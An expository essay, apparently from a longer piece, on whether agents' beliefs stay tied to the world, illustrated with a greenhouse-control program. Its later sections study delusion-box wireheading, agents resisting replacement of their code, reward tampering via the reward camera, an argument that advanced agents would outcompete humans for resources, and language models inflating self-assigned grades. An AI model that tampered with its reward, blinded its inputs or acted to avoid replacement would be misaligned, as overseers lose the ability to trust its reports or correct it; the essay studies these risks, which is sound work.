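Natural latents guarantee that two models share a variable, but not that the variable is about the right thing. The two observables can be separate in time instead of space, so they could be a capped thermometer's readings at noon and one minute later. The temperature under the cap barely changes in that minute and may be close to a natural latent of the two readings. Successive versions of the program could then translate their estimates into one another almost perfectly, even though none of the estimates tracked the greenhouse any longer. Also, no condition on probabilities can distinguish between things that always occur together, such as the frog's flies and its food.

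### What a rewrite has to preserve

The old and new beliefs are therefore about the same thing only if the rewrite preserves both a translation between the models and the connection to the object. The program can test the translation by itself if it keeps its old logs. It runs both models on them and checks that it can compute the old estimate from the new variables. This check is much stronger if the old estimate could be recovered from two or more separate sources, which is a reason to keep a second thermometer even if its readings add little to the first.

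It is harder to test from inside the program whether the new variable is still connected to its object, because that depends on what corrects the variable when it is wrong. If the program accepts edits because they predict the next reading better, the variable's content can drift towards whatever produces the readings. If it accepts them because they agree with a gardener who walks around with a separate thermometer, the variable is still corrected against the greenhouse air. Selection theories, success theories and Evans's dominant-source account all favour the second arrangement, although they define content differently. Fodor's theory doesn't, but under that theory the number was never about the greenhouse.

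Sometimes an old concept splits, leaving no single thing for the new beliefs to be about. Hartry Field argued that this happened to Newton's word "mass", which corresponds partly to each of two quantities in relativity and exactly to neither. The greenhouse program has the same problem when it discovers that the air has layers. Its old logs best fit the layer at the thermometer's height. But the heating routine used the logged number to keep tomatoes alive, and if the tomatoes grow near the floor, the temperature of the floor layer is a better replacement for that number. To choose between the layers, the new version of the program needs a record of what the old number was used for as well as its past values.

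## Whether success requires true beliefs

A rewrite can preserve what a belief is about and still leave the belief badly wrong. An agent with goals seems to have a reason to prevent this, because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. If the reason is strong enough, a more capable agent will keep its beliefs accurate without anyone having to make it do so.

### The value of free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. Accepting it is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and declining it is worth nothing, so the agent accepts. Now suppose that a free test predicts how the bet will turn out and is right 80% of the time, whether the bet is going to win or lose. The four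 possible cases have these probabilities:

| | Test predicts a win | Test predicts a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bet wins | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Bet loses | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If the test predicts a win, the agent accepts, which contributes 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40. If the test predicts a loss, accepting would contribute 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20, so the agent declines and gets nothing. The test therefore raises the value of the agent's position from 0.2 to 0.4.

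The general proof relies on the fact that the agent's probabilities after the evidence, averaged over the results it might see, equal its probabilities before. The same is then true of the expected utility (EU) of any act a, where e stands for a possible result:

EU(a) = Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Accepting the bet regardless of the test, for example, is worth 0.40 − 0.20, which is the original 0.2. An agent without the evidence has to choose one act for all the results. An agent with it can choose the best act for each result, and this can't be worse, because it could still choose the same act every time:

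Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = max EU(a)

*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) gives this proof for organisms, with reproductive value in place of utility. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives a shorter, geometric argument. The expected utility of each act, plotted against the agent's probabilities, is a straight line. The value of the best act follows the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. Evidence spreads the agent's probabilities out around their starting point, and on a curve that bends upwards, this can raise the average value but not lower it.

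Evidence is useful only if some result would change the agent's choice. For this bet, the test has to be right more than 60% of the time. If it were right only 55% of the time, the bet would still be worth accepting after a predicted loss, so the test would be useless. Similarly, the greenhouse program has an incentive to learn the air temperature but not the colour of the gardener's boots, which wouldn't change its choice.

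The theorem is also about the utility the agent expects, calculated with its own probabilities. If the agent believes that the test is right 80% of the time when it is actually wrong 80% of the time, it will expect to gain 0.4 on average, but it will accept mostly losing bets and lose 0.2. So the theorem gives even a badly anchored agent a reason to look for evidence, but doesn't ensure that the agent will interpret the evidence correctly.

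### Where the incentive fails

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions of Good's theorem: the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its choices are consistent over time, and its prior is a proper probability distribution. The last condition excludes, for example, a prior spread evenly over infinitely many hypotheses, for which the averaging step of the proof can fail. The proof also assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent can ignore it, that beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to, and that the agent trusts the beliefs it will form. Kevin Dorst has connected this last assumption to the value of free evidence.

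The incentive fails most simply when the test costs too much. If the test costs 0.3, the agent gets 0.1 by taking it, less than the 0.2 it would get by betting without it.

The value of evidence depends partly on whether the agent is free to ignore it. Suppose the agent has to accept the bet whenever the test predicts a win and decline whenever it predicts a loss. If the test is right 55% of the time, this arrangement is worth only 0.15. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that hold a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its worst case. Free information can have negative value for such an agent if the agent has to act on it, but not if the agent can ignore it.

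Brian Skyrms showed in 1984 that the theorem also fails in some games, because they violate the condition that acts don't affect the probabilities of states. For example, the person offering the bet might withdraw it after learning that the agent took the test, which would reduce its value from 0.2 to zero. Beliefs that help make themselves true violate the same condition.

An agent whose preferences change over time may want to keep its later self ignorant. Suppose that during the day the greenhouse program cares only about the tomatoes, but at night it also cares about saving gas and turns on the heating only if the probability of frost exceeds 0.2. Without a forecast the probability is 0.3, so it heats the greenhouse every night. A free forecast would change the probability to 0.1 on half of the nights and 0.5 on the other half. The program would then leave the heating off half the time,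 and frost would reach the tomatoes on one night in twenty. The program therefore serves its daytime goal better if it never reads the forecast. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) credits Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti with showing that people whose preferences are inconsistent over time can gain from ignoring information in this way.

### An agent that gains by being wrong

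Brunnermeier and Parker's own model concerns beliefs that are pleasant to hold. A person who looks forward to a good future is happier now, so their happiness at any moment depends partly on the future utility their beliefs lead them to expect. Their well-being is their average happiness over time, calculated from the true probabilities. Optimal beliefs maximize this average.

In the simplest version, an investor divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one, then spends the proceeds in the next period:

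well-being = ½ × (utility she expects) + ½ × (average utility she will really get)

Optimism increases the first term and decreases the second, because it leads her to choose the wrong investments. But a little optimism does little harm. The second term peaks smoothly at the rational investment, so a small departure barely lowers it, whereas her enjoyment of the future rises in proportion to her optimism. In economists' terms, the gain is first-order and the loss is second-order.

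For example, suppose the investor can stake any fraction of her money on the earlier bet, and her utility is the natural logarithm of the money she ends up with. If she correctly believes that the bet wins with probability 0.6, she will stake 20% of her money. If she believes the probability is 0.61, she will stake 22%. The utility she looks forward to then rises by about 0.0043, while the utility she will get on average falls by only about 0.0002. Her optimal belief is about 0.82, which is a large bias. She then stakes about 65% of her money, and her average utility is lower than if she didn't bet at all.

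Brunnermeier and Parker prove that when a risky asset's average return differs from the safe asset's, investors with optimal beliefs either take larger positions than rational investors or bet in the opposite direction. They may also buy assets that resemble lottery tickets and lose money on average. In one example market, the good outcome has a true probability of 0.75. Of the otherwise identical investors, 78% believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it.

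These beliefs are still partly anchored. An investor can't believe in something that has no chance of happening, such as winning a lottery without a ticket, and she revises her distorted prior by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. But she doesn't know the prior is distorted and can't find out by examining her own beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker answer the objection that evolution would eliminate people like her by arguing that optimal beliefs become more accurate as mistakes become more harmful, that many environments reward risk-taking, and that happiness is good for health. The first reply has limits, since an investor who held the belief of 0.82 and made the bet repeatedly would almost certainly lose nearly all her money.

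The effect depends on the pleasure of anticipation. If well-being leaves out both anticipation and memory, rational beliefs are optimal again. Optimism would therefore help the greenhouse program only if its designers scored it partly on the temperatures it predicted.

### The good regulator theorem

An agent might have an incentive to form accurate beliefs and still be able to succeed without them. A 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby denies this in its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out what they proved. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the two together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it minimises the outcome's entropy, or average surprise. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest regulators that achieve this minimum always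 respond to the same state in the same way. They counted this fixed mapping from states to responses as a model.

The mapping is fixed because a regulator that alternates between two responses to the same state can make the outcome less predictable than if it stuck to one of them, and if both lead to the same outcome, alternating adds needless complexity.

Critics usually say that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title claims. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the theorem excludes good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping may assign the same response to every state. Suppose thick walls and warm soil keep a greenhouse at a steady 20 degrees as long as its heater stays on low. A heater stuck on low would regulate that greenhouse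 perfectly, so by Conant and Ashby's standard it would be a model of the greenhouse. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a greenhouse that is always at 5 degrees has a perfectly predictable temperature but is too cold to grow tomatoes.

Later results repair parts of the argument. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves that every good regulator has a model, in a different sense of the word, but the model can be trivial, as in cases like the stuck heater. The internal model principle in control theory, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, has more substance. It implies that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For instance, to cancel a daily cycle in the outside temperature exactly, the controller needs some internal part that also repeats every 24 hours.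 However, the principle applies to perfect regulation, which real agents rarely achieve.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume reasonable competence at many goals instead of perfect regulation of one quantity. Their environment, like de Blanc's models, has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities for each action. But here the agent can observe the state completely and can eventually reach any state from any other. The transition probabilities are the facts the agent may or may not know, and a world model is an approximation of them.

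The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several such subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to report it to. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n,

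probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any agent could achieve

where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent always has at least 90% of the best possible chance. This definition does not mention beliefs, and the agent may have learned its behaviour in any way at all.

Richens and colleagues infer what an agent must know from how it chooses between two goals. Suppose opening the roof vent on a hot afternoon has a 0.3 probability of cooling the greenhouse to a comfortable temperature within ten minutes. The agent has to let the greenhouse get hot and then open the vent, 99 times over. It must choose whether to aim for the vent working at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. As r rises, an ideal agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 30. An observer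 can see the switch in the agent's actions and divide 30 by 100 to get the probability of 0.3. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability of a transition, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

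For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that never fails at goals of depth 101 must encode the probability to within about 0.07. For an agent with half the best possible chance of success, the bound is 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. Long tasks therefore require accurate knowledge even from an agent that often fails at them. The proof also requires only n of these either-or goals, not the whole class.

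The bound is much less demanding for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an agent that is perfect at goals of depth 101 may still misestimate that probability by 0.014, so it could treat the event as impossible. Such an agent might know how the vent usually behaves but not that its motor sometimes catches fire.

Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved by the next action, an optimal agent's choices can't be used to derive a useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will choose the vent over the fan whether their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1.

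They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. But agents that did well on average at deeper goals yielded more accurate models, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict definition of competence, although the environment was very small and its states were fully visible.

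*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe. It also requires less of the agent, which only has to handle deep goals built from two different subgoals. Both versions show that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Still, the theorem avoids the main weakness of Conant and Ashby's result, because an agent that always did the same thing would fail at most of the goals.

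### Does fitness beat truth?

Some cognitive scientists argue nearly the opposite. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, compares two ways an organism might choose between things it perceives. In the "Truth" strategy, the organism works out the most probable state of the world behind each perception, then chooses the perception whose state has the highest fitness, or benefit to the organism. In the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages fitness over all the states that might lie behind each perception and chooses the perception with the highest average.

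In their example, there are three foods with fitness values of 20, 4 and 3. The best food is rare, with a prior probability of 1/7, while each of the others has a probability of 3/7. The organism can have two sensations, and each food causes them with different probabilities. After Bayes' rule, the situation is as follows:

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
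| First sensation | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second sensation | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

An organism that uses the Truth strategy interprets the first sensation as the food worth 4 and the second as the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 on average. One that uses Fitness-only chooses the second and averages 6.6. In competition, organisms that use Fitness-only would drive those that use Truth to extinction.

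For an organism with N possible sensations, the general theorem gives a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), over all possible fitness functions and priors, that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth. The bound is 0.8 for 11 sensations and approaches 1 as N grows. Fitness-only chooses the option with the highest average fitness by definition, so it can fail to win only if both strategies prefer the same option, and the formula comes from counting how often that would happen. The two preferences depend on the same fitness function and probabilities, so they will often agree, especially if the senses are precise, but the count treats them as unrelated.

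A more basic problem is that Fitness-only, as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses more information about the world than Truth does. It needs the probability of every state, while Truth discards everything except its best guess. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single guess is worse than acting on the full probabilities, which is what Good's agent already does. Prakash and colleagues do not think that perception involves inference about the objective world, and say that they put both strategies in this framework only to compare them. They could add that evolution might build in a preference for the second sensation, without the organism representing any foods or probabilities. That would work only while the foods kept the same values. Prakash and colleagues claim that the theorem also holds when fitness changes over time, because Fitness-only still does at least as well as Truth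 at each moment. But an organism has to recalculate its averages whenever the values change, which requires the probabilities.

The earlier simulations behind this view have a different design. Mark et al. (2010) compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine by hiding how it works. Gathering evidence takes an organism time and energy, and such an interface reduces both. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the idea with a frog whose eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. If the frog has only a few possible perceptions, it should use them to distinguish good water from bad, so that very fresh and very salty water look the same. In the simulations, perceptual systems of this kind consistently drove out those that preserved the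 order of salt levels.

Berke and colleagues reply that a frog does more than lay eggs. If it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to distinguish fresh water from very salty water. They tested this with simulated organisms that perceived 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. In each generation, 1,000 organisms made 100 choices and reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. An organism always knew which payoff function applied and could change its choices to suit, but it couldn't change which amounts looked red. Berke and colleagues called a perceptual system veridical if one colour covered all the smaller amounts and the other covered all the larger ones. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of several numbers of payoff functions:

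| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical system became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final organisms divided the amounts as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six. With only one function, few winners were veridical, and most of those were veridical only because the payoff happened to be high at one end of the scale.

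This argument depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If water looked different to a frog that wanted to eat and a frog that wanted to lay eggs, each way of seeing it could be a separate interface. Berke and colleagues cite illusions that persist after people learn the truth as evidence that goals and knowledge don't change what people see, but they admit that this is controversial. Perception can also count as "veridical" here while conveying little, since an organism that sees only two colours can tell little more than whether there is a lot of something or a little. The payoffs also followed smooth curves, so similar amounts usually had similar payoffs. If the payoffs had been unrelated to the order of the amounts, perceiving that order would have given no advantage. Even so, the reply undermines the broad claim that selection favours perception that hides the truth,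 because real animals have many goals and live in a world where similar things often have similar effects.

### Which facts an agent has to track

An agent with one fixed goal can succeed while knowing very little. The frog that only lays eggs needs to rank its perceptions, and the agent that only pursues immediate outcomes needs to rank its actions. An agent with varied goals needs to know more, because a fact that is irrelevant to one goal may determine the best action for another. The theorem of Richens and colleagues and the simulations of Berke and colleagues both support this conclusion, although "accurate" means something very different in each. An agent that can pursue many goals over many steps has to track the common effects of its actions.

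An agent can succeed without tracking facts that would never change its choices, events too rare to affect its success much, or anything that takes more effort to learn than it is worth. It can also succeed without knowing some causes. Richens and colleagues describe two variables that change together, such as the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse. An agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of their joint changes without knowing which affects the other. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), an agent does need causal knowledge if it has to adapt to a wide enough range of changed environments.

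Adapting also requires responsiveness. An agent needs beliefs that change with the facts only if it has to stay competent when its environment changes. The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, so a program that learned them last year and then stopped learning would still count as competent. The same program would start to fail if a pane of glass cracked and the greenhouse began to lose heat faster.

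None of this determines what the beliefs are about. If the greenhouse program's goals concern only its thermometer readings, it can be competent at all of them with the cap closed, and the theorem then implies that it has an accurate model of how its actions affect the readings. Richens and colleagues also consider agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. The same method recovers that model, including its errors. So competence is evidence of accurate beliefs about the greenhouse only if the goals are about the greenhouse and someone measures success there.

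## Agents that can control their own inputs

An agent whose goals concern only its own inputs can achieve them by changing the part of the world that produces those inputs, or by producing the inputs itself. If the greenhouse program's goal is a thermometer reading of 20, it can heat the greenhouse, or it can close the cap and warm the small amount of air underneath. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of idealised agent would choose to produce their own inputs.

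Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box between this environment and the agent. At each step the agent takes an action with two parts, one for the inner environment and one that is a small program for the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

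The agents all plan as AIXI does and differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, worth half as much for each step of delay | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
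| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can by a set time | Does not use it consistently |

### Why three of the agents use the box

Let p be the probability that the reward-seeker gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it gets the maximum reward of 1 whenever the box exists. If it doesn't try, it expects r in worlds that contain a box, and at most 1 in worlds that don't:

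value of using the box ≥ p × 1

value of not using it ≤ p × r + (1 − p) × 1

The first is certain to be larger once p exceeds p × r + 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes two thirds. If r is 0.9, it may not switch until p is about 0.91. The agent may switch earlier in either case, because the second line generously assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in every world without a box. If honest work earns 0.5 in both kinds of world, the agent switches when p passes one half.

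The goal-seeker will use the box at a much lower value of p. Suppose achieving its goal honestly would take ten steps, but the shortest series of observations that counts as success is three steps long. Using the box is then worth at least p × 2⁻³, while honest work is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128.

Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the predictor's remaining hypotheses, measured by their weight, so the predictor can make about 1,000 mistakes while learning an environment with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But the hypothesis that there is some kind of programmable box covers many environments and has a much larger prior. If that prior is 2⁻²⁰, the predictor can put most of its weight on this hypothesis after about 20 mistakes. It then programs the box to output, for example, an endless string of zeros, and never makes another mistake.

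The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, wants a history that was as improbable as possible under its prior, because such a history rules out the most environments. It can tell worlds with a box apart by observing the inner environment, but not by reading output it programmed itself. It may still try the box to learn how the box works, so the claim is only that it won't use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements, not theorems, and support them with arguments rather than proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeker concerns an optimal version that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

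### Faking a reward and going blind

The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations to meet their objectives, so they lose information about the world. The reward-seeker can replace only the reward, which is one part of each observation, and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but point out that, unlike a human user, it keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. A greenhouse program of this kind could give itself the maximum reward every minute and still have accurate, responsive beliefs about the dying tomatoes.

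The agent would have little reason to maintain those beliefs, though, because evidence can't improve its choices once it has a permanent supply of maximum reward. Its beliefs could stay anchored if its inputs happened to remain open, but its goals would no longer lead it to keep those inputs open.

The predictor's behaviour is more worrying for anyone who wants to build an agent that cares about accuracy, because scoring the agent on its predictions looks like the obvious method. Such scoring works for a forecaster that can only watch, but an agent that also acts can raise its score by making its observations easier to predict. The greenhouse program could do this by closing the cap, since the air under the cap hardly changes.

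### When the environment can rewrite the agent

These agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the world can damage them. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. An optimal reward-seeker always gives itself a reward of 1 while its code is intact, and the simpleton always gets 0. This reward is the same as the survival agent's utility, so the two agents behave identically. Ring and Orseau argue that the same will often be true in more realistic conditions.

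The threat of being replaced gives a reward-seeking agent a reason to observe the world again. A greenhouse program that gives itself the maximum reward now needs accurate information about whether a technician is coming to replace it, but it has reason to monitor the tomatoes only if their death would bring the technician. It has an incentive to be accurate only about threats to its code and whatever helps it avoid them.

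Even that incentive has gaps. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this rule, it never takes the action again. If the rule later changes, the agent won't find out. This is the same failure as with the unopened roof vent, except that here the belief was accurate at first.

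The goal-seeker and the predictor have a harder problem, since they need to watch for danger and using the box would stop them from seeing it. The goal-seeker might first find a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box. If the world is too dangerous for that, it might pursue its goal without the box, or use the box at once if pursuing the goal without it is the more dangerous option. For the predictor, any observation that could help it survive might also cause a prediction error. The knowledge-seeker must survive too, because a simpleton learns nothing, but it doesn't become a mere survival agent, since staying intact doesn't by itself give it new information.

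### Basing utility on a model of the world

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, but most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looks for a remedy that lets the designer choose the goal. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, and because he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

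His agent works in two stages. It first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states in that model, weighted by their probabilities:

utility of a history = Σ P(state | history, model) × utility of the state

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three on-off variables that usually go through a cycle of seven states, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the first variable takes the wrong value. The agent can observe the first and third variables, and it gets utility when one of its actions matches the second. It can also overwrite its observations with any values. The second variable copies the first variable's value from the previous step, so the agent always knows it as long as it sees its real observations. If it overwrites them for one step, its chance of a match falls from 1 to 0.99, and if it keeps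 overwriting them, its guesses eventually become little better than chance. Hibbard proves that this agent won't choose to overwrite its observations.

This incentive depends on the 1% chance of an error. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to keep observing, so it would place no higher value on keeping its inputs open. In the greenhouse, doors, weather and worn heaters create plenty of uncertainty. But a program that believed its model was perfect would have no reason to leave the thermometer uncovered, even if the model was wrong.

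Hibbard also says that his examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. Designers have to describe what they want before the agent has learned a model, and the agent later looks for something in the model that fits the description. It may find nothing, or several things. If the cap was already closed while the greenhouse program was learning, the best match for "the air temperature" could be the temperature of the air under the cap. The program would then protect its view of the wrong thing. Training is also risky because Hibbard gives the agent a separate utility function for that stage. If that function rewarded correct predictions, the agent could have the same reason as the predictor to use the box before its final goal took effect.

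In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the remedy requires an accurate model but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply to the complaint that his agent could fail, but such simple mistakes tend to become obvious, whereas a model of the air under the cap would keep predicting every reading correctly.

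Even with a good model, an agent that takes its goal from people's judgements could still change those people so that they are easier to please. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes that the agent evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. For example, a greenhouse program that judged next year's tomatoes by its owner's current standards would gain nothing by persuading the owner to accept dead plants.

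### Seeking knowledge in a noisy world

The knowledge-seeker avoids Hibbard's difficulty of describing a goal, but it handles noise badly. Ring and Orseau's version seeks observations that are improbable under its prior. Each one eliminates a hypothesis if the world is deterministic, but when events involve chance, an improbable observation can teach the agent nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an agent that maximises surprise will be distracted by noise instead of working out which environment it is in.

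Suppose the greenhouse has three lamps, and the program has a different belief about each:

- Lamp A flashes at random, and the program already knows that it is on half the time.
- Lamp B is either always on or always off, with equal probability.
- Lamp C is either on 90% of the time or off 90% of the time, with equal probability.

At first, each lamp offers one bit of surprise, because the program gives a probability of one half to finding it on. But the expected information is the surprise that remains after subtracting the noise that would still be there if the program knew the truth:

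expected information = entropy of the observation − average entropy once the environment is known

This is zero for Lamp A, one bit for Lamp B, and about 0.53 bits for Lamp C. After one look at Lamp B, the program has nothing more to learn about it. An agent that maximised surprise would then prefer to watch Lamp A forever. If its delusion box could generate random numbers, the agent would also have a reason to use the box.

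In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent that maximises expected information. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI isn't guaranteed to do.

The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and the version of the agent that considers every computable environment is uncomputable. The agent also pursues knowledge without regard for anything else its designers might want. If a greenhouse program with this goal had nothing more informative to do, it would freeze the tomatoes to see what happened. Adding some curiosity to another goal would reduce that problem but also weaken the agent's reason for leaving the delusion box alone.

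### What an advanced agent would take its reward to be

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that the problem can arise even if the agent has no convenient box for controlling its inputs. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He assumes that measuring success is a solved problem, because a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this number.

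The agent's experience fits at least two hypotheses. The reward could be the number on the magic box, or it could be whatever number reaches the agent through the camera. The two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as nobody interferes with the camera, so ordinary training can't show which is right. The agent could find out by interfering once. Because the camera determines what the agent receives, the test would support the second hypothesis. The agent would then get the most reward by controlling the camera and ignoring the state of the world.

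Reward tampering differs from the predictor's self-deception because the agent tampers only after forming an accurate belief about where its reward comes from. More accurate beliefs make the problem worse, so keeping an agent's beliefs anchored to the world doesn't guarantee that it will do what its designers intended.

The test can also be worthwhile long before the agent is confident that tampering will work. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work, loses one step's reward if it tries to tamper and fails, and gets a reward of 1 per step for the next thousand steps if it succeeds. Success gains 500 and failure loses 0.5, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above about one in a thousand. Ring and Orseau's threshold of two thirds is much higher because their calculation leaves out the option of trying the box and then going back to honest work.

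According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues also conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete humanity for resources such as energy. Ring and Orseau's survival agent suggests that an agent that already controls its reward could still use resources to make losing that control less likely, and further protection may always be of some use.

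The argument holds only if the agent chooses its actions by planning for future reward over a long period, its prior does not rule out the camera hypothesis or make it extremely unlikely, a trial sacrifices little reward, and the agent has actions that can reach the camera. Cohen discusses several designs that could make one of these conditions false, including agents that imitate people, agents that avoid risk, and "myopic" agents that care only about the next reward. A myopic agent would have no reason to spend a year gaining control of a camera, but it would still cover the lens if that took one step.

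The most common objection is to the planning assumption. Hear This Idea notes that some critics doubt that trained systems get or want reward at all. The training procedure uses reward as a signal to adjust a system, and the resulting system may just have habits that led to high reward in the past. A greenhouse program trained this way might check the thermometer and adjust the heater without representing the reward or its source. This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which explicitly calculates future reward, and it is weaker the more a trained system plans ahead using a learned model of its training. Whether systems trained by reward come to plan for it is an empirical question.

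### Letting language models grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which a learned system could set its own reward. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, each followed by an update that made highly rewarded outputs more likely.

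The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the model's control over its reward.

The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. With external scoring, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so a large part of the inflation occurred without any incentive. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, control over the reward produced inflation of only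 about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

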